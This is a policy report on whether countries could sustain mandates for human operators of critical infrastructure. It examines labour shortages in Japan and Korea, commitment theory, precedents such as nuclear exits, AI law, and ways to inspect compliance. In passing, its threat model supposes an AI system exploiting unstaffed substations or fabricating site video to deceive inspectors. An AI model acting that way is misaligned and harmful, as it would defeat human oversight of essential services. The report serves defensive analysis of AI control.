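Pay explains part of the difference in vacancies between industries. According to the Korea Labor Institute, transport workers in Korea earn 4.47 million won a month, only 6% more than the average employee, while electricity and gas workers earn 87% more than average. But water and waste pay about the same as transport and have far fewer vacancies, possibly because staff turnover is lower.

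### Whether today's rates say anything about 2040

National vacancy rates change too quickly for ageing to be the main cause. Germany's rate rose from 0.9% at the end of 2006 to 4.5% at the end of 2022, then fell to 2.4% by autumn 2025, although its population kept ageing. Japan's rate fell from 2.7% in 2019 to 1.8% in 2020, as the pandemic struck, and returned to 2.6% in 2022. Italy's fell by 0.4 percentage points in the year to early 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus job vacancy rate holds steady in early 2026* (2026).

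Vacancy rates don't rise with population age across countries either. Italy has a higher old-age ratio than Germany but a lower vacancy rate. Poland's working-age population is projected to fall by over a third by 2064, yet its vacancy rate was only 0.80% in mid-2026, according to *The demand for labour in the Quarter 2 of 2026* from GUS, the national statistics office.

Korea faces the steepest ageing, but its demand for workers is currently weak. The OECD finds that vacancies per unemployed person fell from 0.29 in 2023 to 0.17 at the end of 2025. Financial News' *0.39 Jobs Per Job Seeker* (2025) uses another count and reports 0.39 openings per jobseeker in June 2025, the lowest figure in 26 years. Using today's vacancies to predict the 2040s would make Korea look like one of the safest places to require human operators.

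A utility's low vacancy rate could also rise a long way. If 3% of its staff leave each year and its vacancy rate is 0.3%, it takes about five weeks to replace each one. If instead 6.7% retired each year, as in the ageing company described earlier (300 of 4,500 staff), the vacancy rate would be only 0.7% if replacements still took five weeks, but 6.7% if they took a year. The figures for 2025 would not show the retirements or the delay.

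### Two forecasts for Japan

Labour forecasts are meant to account for such changes directly. METI's March 2026 projection of a workforce in rough balance, described earlier, is based on a growth plan and assumes that the economy grows by 1.7% a year after inflation and that domestic investment reaches 200 trillion yen in fiscal 2040. To estimate the available workforce, METI multiplies the projected population by expected employment rates for each age group and prefecture. It includes foreign workers and expects a larger share of the population to work. It then divides the workers needed and the workers available by occupation, mostly by extending past trends, and reduces the number needed where AI and robots could do the work.

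The table gives the results in millions of workers.

| Occupation | Employed in 2022 | Needed in 2040 | Available in 2040 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 14.55 | 10.39 | 14.76 | +4.37 |
| Professional and technical | 12.88 | 18.67 | 16.86 | −1.81 |
| – of these, putting AI and robots to use | 2.36 | 7.82 | 4.43 | −3.39 |
| Hands-on | 36.37 | 32.83 | 30.23 | −2.60 |
| – of these, factory production | 8.35 | 7.31 | 5.25 | −2.06 |

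Across the three main groups, the number of workers needed and the number available both total 61.9 million, and the surpluses and shortages METI gives for Japan's regions cancel out to within about 10,000 people. This suggests that METI's method makes the two totals match, so its conclusion that Japan will have no large overall shortage is closer to an assumption than a finding.

Nearly four-fifths of the shortage of hands-on workers is in factory production. Construction would be short of 310,000 hands-on workers. Transport and post would have 260,000 too many, even though that industry has one of Japan's highest vacancy rates today. METI doesn't give a figure for utilities.

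Recruit Works Institute's *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan*, published in 2023, forecast a shortfall of 11 million workers in 2040, with 68.7 million needed and 57.7 million available. About half of the difference from METI's forecast comes from labour supply, which METI expects to be 63.0 million, or 5.4 million higher. The rest comes from labour demand.

METI's forecast of the number of available workers is probably more accurate than Recruit Works Institute's. Recruit Works Institute used a 2017 population projection with 59.8 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2040, while the newer official projection implies about 62 million. The institute also expected the number of available workers to stay roughly level for a few years from 65.9 million in 2022, but Japan had 68.3 million people in work in 2025.

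Recruit Works Institute's forecast keeps the mix of occupations within each industry as it was in the 2020 census, so it assumes that AI replaces no clerks and nothing replaces drivers. It also assumes little economic growth, and warns that faster growth would make the shortage worse. METI assumes faster growth, but also that AI, robots and better training will save the labour of about 2 million workers. As a result, Recruit Works Institute expects a shortage of 1.6 million clerks, technicians and specialists combined, while METI expects a surplus of millions of clerks. The two forecasts also disagree about transport, where Recruit Works Institute expects a shortage of almost a million drivers, couriers, warehouse staff and train operators.

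A forecast that leaves out AI's effect on office work already looks out of date. METI's forecast has a different weakness, because it expects Japan to have only 4.4 million of the 7.8 million people needed to put AI and robots to use. If firms can't find the engineers to install the robots, they will need more hands-on workers than METI projects. This scarce group includes mechanical engineers, so utilities would be competing for them too.

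### Korea's 1.22 million workers

The Korea Employment Information Service, a state body, produces Korea's official outlook for 2024 to 2034. Asia Business Daily's *Jobs to Drop Sharply From 2030* (2026) reports that employment will rise by 367,000 by 2029 and then fall by 303,000 over the next five years. The labour force, which also includes people looking for work, grew by 2.56 million in the previous decade but is projected to grow by only 136,000 from 2024 to 2034.

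The news report also says that Korea would need more than 1.22 million additional workers by 2034. This figure is the difference between two scenarios, not a forecast of unfilled jobs. The baseline has 28.64 million people in work in 2034 and growth of 1.6% a year. In the alternative scenario, women, young people and older people participate in the labour force at Japan's 2024 rates, which puts 29.86 million people in work and raises growth to 2.0%. Korea would therefore need the additional workers only to achieve the faster growth.

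Earlier Korean estimates were lower. The outlook for 2022 to 2032 projected a shortage of up to 900,000 workers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Labor Shortage Due to Low Birthrate and Aging Population*. In 2022, Korea's audit board had projected a shortage of 370,000 by 2035. The auditors objected that the labour ministry based its estimate of the workers needed on the number already employed, so demand could never exceed supply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Audit Board*. METI's balanced totals may have a similar flaw.

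For a mandate, the occupations in the Korean outlook matter more than the total. Korea will lose about 180,000 machine operator and assembler jobs and 128,000 skilled craft jobs by 2034, according to The Korea Times' *AI expected to heavily cut jobs in sales, manufacturing over next decade*. The combined 308,000 is slightly more than the 288,000 operators that a mandate covering 1% of Korean jobs would need. Former machine operators would be easier to train for substation work than former clerks. However, many of these jobs will disappear when workers retire, and those workers will not be looking for new jobs.

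National forecasts are a poor basis for ranking countries, because two forecasts for Japan in the same year can differ by 11 million workers. A German, Italian or Chinese forecast made by another method would be hard to compare with either. The UN's population projections are safer to use, even though they leave out pay, skills and machines.

### Whether AI could free office workers for infrastructure

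The surplus clerks in METI's forecast could staff a mandate. Japan's electricity, gas, heat and water companies employ 330,000 people, so hiring one surplus clerk in 13 would double their workforce. A mandate covering 1% of Japanese jobs in 2040 would need about 630,000 operators, or one surplus clerk in seven. In a variant where AI improves faster, METI lowers its estimate of the clerks needed to 6.8 million, which would raise the surplus to about 8 million. New infrastructure would employ few of them. METI estimates that a 500-billion-yen offshore wind project would need about 240 workers a year once running.

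For this to work, people would have to leave or avoid office work, retrain, move to where the jobs are and accept the pay.

METI does not forecast that its 4.4 million surplus clerks will lose their jobs. It estimates that 14.8 million clerks will be available in 2040, slightly more than Japan has now, largely by extending past trends in who does office work. Some of the surplus clerks are still at school and could choose another career, and those already in work may stay where they are. In early 2026, 24% of Japanese workplaces had an overstaffed department, but only 6% had done anything about it, according to 厚生労働省's *労働経済動向調査（令和８(2026)年５月）の概況* (2026), a labour ministry survey of private employers. The most common response was to transfer staff within the firm. Only about one in twenty of the workplaces that acted had dismissed people or asked for volunteers to leave. Japanese firms could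 therefore keep underused clerks for years, and those clerks would not apply for jobs at grid companies.

In Korea, AI may be keeping young people out of office jobs. The number of people aged 15 to 29 in work was 191,000 lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 45th monthly fall in a row. Financial News' *Employment Rose by More Than 100,000* (2026) attributes this partly to firms replacing new hires with AI and robots, and partly to young people waiting for jobs at large companies. The number of young Koreans is shrinking, but the share of them in work also fell. SBS Star's *Number of Employed Falls for First Time Since Martial Law* reports that professional, scientific and technical services lost 89,000 jobs in the year to May 2026, and that the government has not yet concluded whether AI is to blame. If AI is a major cause, it is making more people available in the age group that utilities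 would most like to train.

Retraining is harder for people in mid-career, and it gives them fewer years in the new job. If an operator needs three years to qualify and retires at 65, a clerk who starts training at 30 will work as a qualified operator for 32 years, but one who starts at 55 will work for only seven. METI projects a surplus of 760,000 humanities graduates in 2040 and a shortage of 910,000 people from industrial high schools, who are natural recruits for utilities. These mismatches remain even though METI's growth plan already assumes some retraining. METI calls for more places at vocational schools and colleges and for adult retraining, but it doesn't estimate how many clerks would take them up. An AI system giving instructions through an earpiece could shorten the training, but it would produce the weakest form of human operation.

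The surplus workers are also in the wrong places. Greater Tokyo would have 1.93 million more workers than it needed in 2040, while five other regions would together be short of about 2.2 million. But the prefectures around greater Tokyo would account for 890,000 of that shortage, so some people could change jobs without moving across the country. Remote places are harder to staff. On the Korean island of Jeju, firms lacked 6.9% of the construction and mining workers they needed in early 2025, compared with 2.4% nationally, according to Jung.

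Pay is a smaller obstacle in electricity than elsewhere. Korean electricity and gas companies pay almost exactly as much as banks and insurers, and 43% more than information and communications firms. A programmer who retrained for the grid could eventually earn more than before, though a 40-year-old beginner would start well below the average. Water and waste companies pay 18% less than information and communications firms, which would deter programmers who could still find programming work, but perhaps not those who had lost their jobs to AI.

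Even pessimistic guesses leave quite a lot of recruits. Suppose half of the clerks METI expects to be surplus leave office work, half of those are willing and able to retrain, and a quarter of those will go where the jobs are. That makes about 273,000 people, not far short of the number now working in Japanese electricity, gas, heat and water. If operators stayed for 40 years, those industries would need only about 8,000 recruits a year to keep their present numbers. The argument therefore works fairly well for a narrow mandate that a government announces early enough for school-leavers to train for it. It works much less well for transport and post, which employ 3.45 million people in Japan, or for a government that has to fill jobs within a year or two.

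### If robots end the shortage

AI could also end the shortage by making robots capable of the hands-on work. In METI's faster variant, the number of people needed to carry and move goods falls from 2.0 million to 1.3 million. *AI and Robotics Technology and Changes in Production Structure* (Fukao, Matsuo and Yoshino, 2025) models Japan's employment in 2040, assuming that AI and robots get cheaper. In its model, adoption also depends on firm size, which could matter for small municipal waterworks.

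A utility would then find staff easily, but it would have less reason to hire them, because the robots that replaced warehouse workers could probably do some of its work too. The cost gap would therefore widen as the shortage ended.

In the invented country used earlier, once the population has aged, the mandate costs $18.8 billion a year for the filled posts, plus the damage caused by leaving one post in twenty empty. Suppose better robots then free enough workers to fill every post and bring the cost of an operator from $96,000 back to $80,000, while the cost of a machine drops from $30,000 to $10,000. The mandate now costs $21 billion a year. That is more than before only if each empty post had been causing less than about $146,000 of damage a year, roughly one and a half times the cost of an operator. At a chokepoint the damage could easily be greater, and capable robots would then make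 the mandate cheaper overall.

The cost gap would widen more for some tasks than for others. METI rates operating and controlling equipment, routine maintenance and inspection as easy to automate, and diagnosing and repairing faults as hard. If METI is right, requiring people in control rooms will become expensive well before requiring them on repair crews.

A low vacancy rate would not show that a mandate was affordable. An electricity company might have no vacancies in 2045 because plenty of people wanted the jobs or because machines already did them. If machines did them, a new mandate would create thousands of posts that the company had never planned to fill.

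## Which governments could keep the promise

How long a human-operation mandate would last depends on both its cost and whether the government has made a credible commitment to it. A commitment is credible if others can expect the government to keep it because breaking it would leave the government worse off. Such a commitment can keep an expensive rule in place for decades, whereas a government can abandon even a cheap rule if nobody defends it.

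Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by giving up some of their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to take its threat to fight seriously. A government could likewise make a mandate slow for later ministers to undo. If a grid company fits its substations with heavy manual switches instead of motorised ones, it will need either very dexterous robots or years of rebuilding before it can do without its crews.

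Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why governments go back on plans even when their aims stay the same. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People expect the government to protect them once enough houses stand on the plain, so they build there anyway, and the government then pays for the defences.

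A mandate could fail in the same way. Suppose that in 2035 utilities expect the government to drop its mandate in 2045. A recruit who needs three years to qualify would then be useful for seven years instead of about 40, so the utilities train hardly anyone. By 2045 operators are scarce, the mandate costs far more than planned, and the government has a good reason to drop it.

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast look for institutions that solve this problem in England, where kings had often failed to repay their lenders. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and many of the people who lent to the government had influence there. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 because lenders now expected repayment. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) dispute part of this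 account because they found that British interest rates stayed high for decades after the revolution, which suggests that new institutions can take a long time to earn trust. If so, a country that wants others to believe in its mandate in 2045 should pass it well before 2040.

### When a mandate survives

A simple condition combines these ideas. A mandate survives in a given year if

C < B + P.

C is the cost of the mandate that year, B is the safety benefit the government sees in it, and P is the penalty for breaking it, all as shares of GDP. The penalty includes lost votes, strikes, compensation, fines and retaliation by other countries. B depends on what ministers believe, so it could be close to zero even in a country that faces a serious danger.

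The table compares two invented countries.

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the mandate | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Safety benefit the government sees | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Penalty for breaking it | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Benefit plus penalty | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Outcome | Keeps the mandate | Drops the mandate |

Northland's mandate costs twice as much as Southland's, but Northland is more likely to keep it. Its unions would strike if the government tried to repeal the law, and its constitution requires a two-thirds vote for repeal. In Southland, a minister can end the mandate by signing an order.

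Southland's decision may also change Northland's. If an AI system needs only one country where machines may do everything, Northland's mandate gives little protection once Southland has dropped its own. Suppose the benefit Northland's government sees then falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. The benefit plus the penalty is now 1.1%, less than the cost, so Northland drops its mandate too.

The mandate also has to last through every year, including years of war or recession. If there is a 2% chance each year that the cost rises above the limit, the mandate has an 80% chance of lasting from the start of 2040 to the end of 2050. If the yearly chance is 10%, the mandate's chance of lasting falls to 31%. Average cost is therefore a poor predictor of whether the mandate will last in a country whose costs or politics swing widely.

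No country has a human-operation mandate of this kind, so nobody has measured B or P for one. The best available evidence is how governments have treated similar rules.

### Japan's review of human-presence rules

The closest case is Japan's review of what it calls analog regulations. A government commission that sat from 2021 to 2023 decided to review about 10,000 legal provisions. The Digital Agency's *Review of analog regulations Status Dashboard* describes them as requiring human visual inspection and permanent or full-time presence. The government had revised 8,038 of the 8,162 provisions that needed changing by the end of 2025. The table gives the breakdown from the Digital Agency's March 2026 slides.

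| Type of rule | Needed changing | Changed by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 1,998 | 1,997 |
| Periodic inspection | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| Permanent or full-time staffing | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| On-site audit | 141 | 141 |
| Training in person | 597 | 585 |
| Paper notices, viewing documents in person, floppy disks and other | 3,233 | 3,133 |

The total of 8,162 provisions overstates the review's relevance to a mandate, because only 4,332 of them, or 53%, concerned inspections, audits or staffing. Most of the rest were about paperwork, such as requirements to submit floppy disks, which has no bearing on who runs a waterworks. The 1,020 staffing rules are the most relevant, and Japan finished revising all of them.

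A revised rule doesn't necessarily remove the person. In construction, the changes let building inspectors inspect, supervising engineers attend and main contractors patrol sites remotely, according to the Digital Agency's slides of December 2025. The agency also reports that the city of Kimitsu, east of Tokyo, now inspects its road bridges with drones instead of by close visual inspection, which has cut outsourcing costs and the time each inspection takes.

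If people fly the drones and study the pictures, bridge inspection in Kimitsu still stops when they stay home. But drones let the same people inspect more bridges, and the old requirement to get close to the structure would no longer prevent software from taking over both jobs if it later became able to do them.

The government checked whether machines could do the work before discarding the old rules. Ministries decided that 1,043 provisions needed technical tests of safety or effectiveness first. One group of trials tested whether cameras and remote control could do work reserved for people with particular skills or experience.

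Firms and towns have also been slower than the national government. The Digital Agency surveyed companies whose products appear in its catalogue of suitable technology. Of those that gave valid answers, 84% could name a case where a customer used their product, but only about a fifth of these saw a direct effect from the rule changes. By March 2025, 10 of Japan's 1,788 local governments had finished reviewing their own rules, and another 404 had started. People may therefore remain in municipal waterworks long after national law stops requiring them.

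The government cites labour shortage as a reason for the review, along with economic growth and convenience. The review has been more closely linked to ageing since November 2025, when a new population strategy headquarters took over the issues that the review's parent council had been handling.

Even so, the review is weak evidence about how Japan would treat a human-operation mandate, because officials wrote the old rules to make sure bridges were inspected, not as AI safeguards. Once drones could inspect bridges too, requiring a person had no remaining benefit, and even a small cost was enough reason to drop the requirement. A mandate meant to keep people indispensable, by contrast, would be most useful once drones were good enough to replace them. The review also doesn't show that Japan is less reliable than Korea or Germany, since there is no similar count for either.

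Japan's current screening of new laws is more of an obstacle. Since late 2022, the Digital Agency has checked the bills that ministries plan to submit for rules that require physical presence. In the ordinary parliamentary session of 2025, it found 140 such provisions, three of them about permanent staffing, in 27 of 59 bills. Ministries agreed to allow or expect digital methods for 136. The agency accepted the other four because the people under inspection might otherwise dodge the inspectors or destroy evidence. The screening was continuing in October 2026, according to the agency's *Efforts to review analog regulations*.

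A Japanese mandate would have to get through this process, and the law behind that process requires the government to keep regulation from hindering the use of information technology. Parliament could write an exemption, but officials defending it in the 2040s would be working against two decades of their own government's policy.

### What happened to nuclear exits

Decisions to leave nuclear power are a second comparison. A country that closes its reactors gives up a useful technology because it considers it dangerous, and then pays every year for replacement fuel, imports or new power stations. Four of the five main countries have made such a decision.

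Germany passed its first law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's government gave the reactors an average of 12 more years in 2010, then reversed itself within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. A large cross-party majority in parliament set the end of 2022 as the final date. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022 and electricity prices soared, the government kept the last three reactors running three and a half months past that date, then closed them.

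Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and the country shut its last reactors in 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94% of those who voted in a 2011 referendum rejected the plan. In 2025, Giorgia Meloni's government approved a draft law that would allow new reactors.

In Korea, President Moon Jae-in announced in 2017 that the country would build no reactors beyond those under way and would retire the old ones. He set this policy through government plans instead of a statute, and his successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, dropped it in 2022.

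Japan's nuclear exit was the shortest. In September 2012 the government set a goal of ending nuclear power during the 2030s. It lost an election that December, the next government abandoned the goal, and the first reactor restarted under new safety rules in 2015. The government estimated that replacing the idle reactors' output with imported fuel cost about 3.6 trillion yen in fiscal 2013. That is about 0.7% of GDP, nearly the same share as the mandate would cost the hypothetical country at its starting point.

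The decisions to abandon nuclear power lasted longer where more people had to agree to undo them, as North and Weingast would predict. A Japanese cabinet and a Korean president could each reverse the decision alone, while a German government needed parliament's approval and voters could overrule an Italian one. Four cases can't establish this, though. Germans had campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s, so the same institutions might not have protected a less popular policy.

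Germany's nuclear exit also survived partly because its utilities had believed the closing date. By 2022 they had ordered no new fuel and had planned their staffing around closure, which made a long extension difficult. Expectations, which undermine government promises in Kydland and Prescott's problem, here helped the government keep one. Under a human-operator mandate, utilities' belief in the promise would help only if it led them to keep training operators.

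The comparison makes a mandate look more durable than it would be, because a nuclear exit is harder to reverse. A country that has closed its reactors has to build new ones, which takes ten years or more and gives opponents time to organise, as Italians did in 2011. A utility could stop complying with a mandate as soon as it received the robots, and returning to human operation would be slow once its crews had left and lost their skills.

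Chernobyl and Fukushima made the danger plain to voters, whereas people may not see an AI system exploit an unstaffed substation until it's too late to respond. The nuclear exits were expensive mainly because of the price of fuel, so Germany's behaviour in a gas crisis is only indirect evidence of what it would do if a third of its line crews retired and nobody applied for the jobs. The comparison excludes China, which has never tried to leave nuclear power.

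### Unions and works councils

Unions could raise the penalty for dropping a mandate because their members can shut off the power or stop the trains. American dockworkers have come closest to winning a mandate themselves. Their contract for ports on the East and Gulf coasts, which runs until 2030, bars equipment that works with no human involvement. Workers at a chokepoint can therefore get such a rule without legislation, but they have to renegotiate it every time the contract expires, and employers will have better machines each time.

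In German firms with more than 2,000 employees, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, but the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. Works councils, which employees elect at each workplace, can force an employer to negotiate compensation when it cuts jobs, but they can't forbid it to automate. Dropping a mandate would therefore mean some expense and perhaps a year or two of negotiation for a German utility, but the workforce could not stop it through board seats and works councils alone.

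Korean unions are more confrontational. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's union warned that no humanoid robot would enter its plants without the union's agreement. A law that took effect in March 2026 widened the grounds for legal strikes to include management decisions that affect working conditions. The law should make it riskier for a Korean company to replace people who want to stay. But power and water utilities, unlike carmakers, are essential services that Korean law requires to keep a minimum level of work going during a strike.

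In Japan, most unions represent the staff of a single company and seldom strike. China allows only one union federation, which the Communist Party controls, so unions there could not punish the government for changing its mind.

Ageing may weaken unions everywhere, because employers can automate as workers retire, without dismissing anyone. The electricity company with 4,500 staff and 100 retirements a year could cut its workforce by a tenth in four and a half years by not replacing them. Existing union members would keep their jobs, and the people who would have been hired are not in the union. A mandate that only forbids dismissals would still let the posts disappear, whereas one that sets a minimum crew for each site would give the union a staffing level to defend.

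### European law

The European Union could constrain Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland more strongly than any national law could. The EU's AI Act already treats AI that keeps critical infrastructure safe as high-risk (European Commission, *AI Act*). According to Sharma and Pursiainen, this includes systems for road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity.

The Act requires human oversight of these systems but not human operation, and even the oversight duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that includes critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. The duties for the first group were originally due to start in August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed both dates in a 2026 amendment, partly because the bodies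 writing the technical standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Those bodies had published one of the standards by October 2026.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment changed little of substance and mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so for critics who share this view, the delay did not go far enough. A human-operation mandate would demand far more than an oversight rule and would meet the same opposition.

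The form of EU law matters more than its current content because a member country such as Germany can't repeal an EU regulation by itself. If Germany ignored one, the Commission could take it to court, and the court could impose fines. Changing a regulation requires a proposal from the Commission and approval from both a large majority of governments and the European Parliament. If the EU wrote a human-operation mandate into a regulation, the penalty for breaking it would rise in every member country, including those with weak governments.

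Binding governments through EU law works best when only one country wants to drop the mandate. Germany might want to do so in 2038, as its retirements peak, while France and Sweden see no need. By the mid-2040s, however, Italy, Spain, Poland and Germany would all be short of young workers, and together they have many of the votes. The postponement of the AI Act shows that member states can loosen a rule together even before it burdens them. Britain can't bind itself this way because it has left the EU, and its parliament can repeal any ordinary law by a simple majority.

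### Korea, Japan and China

Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies that use AI in "high-impact" fields, such as energy and drinking water, to have people supervise it. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, about a third of the cost of employing one electricity worker for a year, so companies would save money by breaking an operator mandate with a similar fine. The government has also promised not to fine anyone under the Act for at least the first year.

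Korea could raise the fine, but its politics would remain a problem. Under the present constitution a president serves a single five-year term, so at least three presidents would have to keep a mandate between 2040 and 2050. Each would gain from saving money while in office and would be gone before any harm appeared. Moon's nuclear policy did not survive even one handover. But a mandate set by statute would be harder to reverse than Moon's plans were, especially when the president's opponents control the legislature.

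Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties and is mainly meant to promote AI. The Digital Agency considers AI indispensable for maintaining public services. But Japan has an advantage over Korea because the same party has governed it for most of the past 70 years. A promise by that party might last longer than a Korean president's, though it would still depend on the party choosing to keep it.

China could impose a mandate faster than any of the others. The Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the large power and telecommunications companies, so it could order people back into control rooms within weeks. For the same reason, nobody inside the country could stop the leadership from cancelling the order.

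The Chinese Communist Party kept its one-child policy for about 35 years, including several years after the working-age population had begun to shrink. It kept its strict Covid-19 controls for almost three years at great expense, then dropped most of them within a few weeks in December 2022. These cases suggest that China can bear a high cost for a long time, and that other countries would get little warning before it stopped.

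Its industrial policy makes a mandate less attractive. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to turn AI research towards physical applications, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to IFR, a trade association for the robot industry that has an interest in emphasising this part of the plan. The plan ends a decade before the period that matters here, but by 2040 it may have produced large robot makers and local governments that depend on them. Both would have good reason to lobby against any law that kept robots out of the grid. A mandate that covered only a few chokepoints would threaten them less, because the robot makers could still sell to factories.

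The best case for China's reliability rests on B instead of P. A party determined to keep control of the country might worry more than an elected government about losing control to an AI system. If it did, it could keep a mandate for human operators without outside pressure. Other governments could not be sure that this concern would outlast the current leaders.

### Whether an agreement could raise the penalty

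In the invented example, Southland's mandate costs it only 0.2% of GDP more than it gains. Suppose other countries agreed to restrict trade with any country that dropped its mandate, at a cost to that country of 0.25% of GDP. Counting the avoided penalty, keeping the mandate would be worth 0.65% of GDP to Southland, just above the cost of 0.6%, so Southland would keep it. Northland would then keep its own mandate, because the benefit of that mandate would not collapse. A modest penalty can therefore have a large effect if it falls on the country closest to dropping its mandate.

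Other countries would have to be willing to impose trade restrictions, though, and these hurt both sides. In 2003, EU finance ministers declined to move towards fining Germany and France for breaking the limit on budget deficits. Germany had been the main advocate of that limit in the 1990s. If several ageing countries wanted to drop their mandates in 2045, each would hesitate to punish the first to do so, since it might be the next to drop its own.

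On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The proposed compact has four parts: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors.

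The compact concerns control over AI systems and the companies that build them, so a country could meet all four aims with fully automated infrastructure. It could still be a useful place to add a human-operator mandate later, since all five of the main countries belong to the G20. Germany and Italy are represented both individually and through the EU.

A binding version looks unlikely soon. Burnham will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027, but *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) notes that his timetable could shift dramatically. Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026), so it can't yet offer its own law as proof of good faith. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek report on a Politico article,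 describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles.

In September 2026, all G20 members, including China, also agreed to something close to the opposite, a set of American guidelines called the Carolina Principles. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that these advise governments not to create new bodies to regulate AI and to consider the cost of delaying useful products. A human-operation mandate would deliberately cause such a delay. The principles are not binding, so they would not prevent a mandate, but they show what these governments were willing to endorse.

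At the same meeting, the United States published the text of an AI Prosperity Compact, reproduced in the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). The compact's signatories pledge to put workers at the center of the change AI brings and to invest voluntarily in training. The compact contains no penalties. A promise like this adds almost nothing to P in the survival condition.

At the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI and said that humans must always bear the ultimate responsibility for decisions. Deccan Herald pointed out that his call went against the position of the United States, which had rejected centralised international control of AI. Modi's proposal would not have kept people in repair crews, because it was about decisions.

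An agreement reached after 2027 could still matter in the 2040s, even with weak penalties, if countries could check each other's compliance. Seeing that others were keeping their mandates would make each country's own mandate look more worthwhile, which would raise B.

### Checking that people run a site

Outsiders would have to establish both that people were present and that the site could not run without them. Presence is much easier to establish. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the similar problem of checking oversight under the EU's AI Act, and describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether the oversight works.

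For a mandate, the checklist would cover payrolls, licences and shift rosters. These are easy to inspect, but a company could easily satisfy them dishonestly by paying ten licensed operators to sit in a break room while machines did their work. Video from the site would not help much, because a capable AI system could fabricate it.

Surprise inspections are harder to cheat, because an inspector who arrives unannounced at three in the morning can see who is turning the valves. Japan's Digital Agency has tried to remove physical inspection almost everywhere, but it makes an exception where the people being inspected might hide the evidence.

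The inspector could also have the crew stop work for a few hours. If the site carries on as normal, including any tasks that the law reserves for people, the company has broken the rule. Some functions would have to stay automatic throughout. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing electricity loads within milliseconds, which no person could do. To check whether the crew understands the plant, the inspector could take away their earpieces and ask them to find and fix a staged fault without AI instructions.

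A dishonest company could cheat on the first of these trials by switching off its robots before the inspector arrived. The site would then stop when the crew stopped, and the company would pass. The inspector would also have to search the site for robot arms, charging points, and motors on valves that are supposed to be manual. Repair work is easier to verify than control-room work because hardware is easier to find than software.

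Inspectors could detect a country abandoning its mandate on a large scale by visiting a random sample of sites. If a country has 1,000 mandated sites and has secretly automated 50 of them, visits to 60 sites chosen at random have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 50. If it has automated only five, the chance falls to about 27%. Because random visits would probably miss violations at only a few sites, inspectors would need to visit every site at the most important chokepoints.

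Governments would object to letting foreign inspectors into the control rooms of their power grids, because what the inspectors learned would also help a saboteur. Governments have accepted comparable inspections of nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency at sites around the world. But those inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records, while no instrument measures whether a control-room crew is necessary.

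The crews might be the best source of information. An operator in Germany or Korea who saw robots taking over work reserved for humans could tell a union, a journalist or a member of parliament. Chinese operators would have far fewer safe ways to report it. Foreign inspectors would therefore matter most in China, but they would probably also find it hardest to get in there.

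## Calculating the ranking and testing it

The figures on ageing, robots, immigration and vacancies give some idea of which governments would find a human-operation mandate expensive, but nobody has measured what a government would lose by breaking one. There seems to be no published ranking of countries by how expensive a mandate would be, so the one below is this report's own. It is based on a composite index, which combines several measures into a single number.

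The method comes from the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The builder first decides what the index should measure and chooses the indicators. Each indicator needs a direction, so that a high score always means more of the same thing, and a common scale, because a number of robots can't be added to a percentage. The builder then chooses the weights and the formula for combining the scores. Finally, the builder varies these choices one at a time to see whether the ranking changes.

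### What the index measures

The index measures cost pressure, meaning how far a country's population and labour market push up the cost of keeping human operators in the 2040s. It does not measure how credible the country's promise to keep them is. A government will keep its mandate while the cost stays below the safety benefit it sees plus the penalty for breaking the mandate, and the index is a rough guide only to the cost. Germany could have the lowest cost pressure and still be the first to drop its mandate if its ministers saw no danger and nobody would punish them.

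The index doesn't estimate the cost itself, so a country with twice another's score does not necessarily face twice the cost. An estimate would require a count of mandated posts and a cost gap for each country, which nobody has.

The four measures are the old-age ratio, robot density, openness to immigration and the vacancy rate. Four is fewer than the five to seven measures per dimension that the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* recommends, though the guide accepts three.

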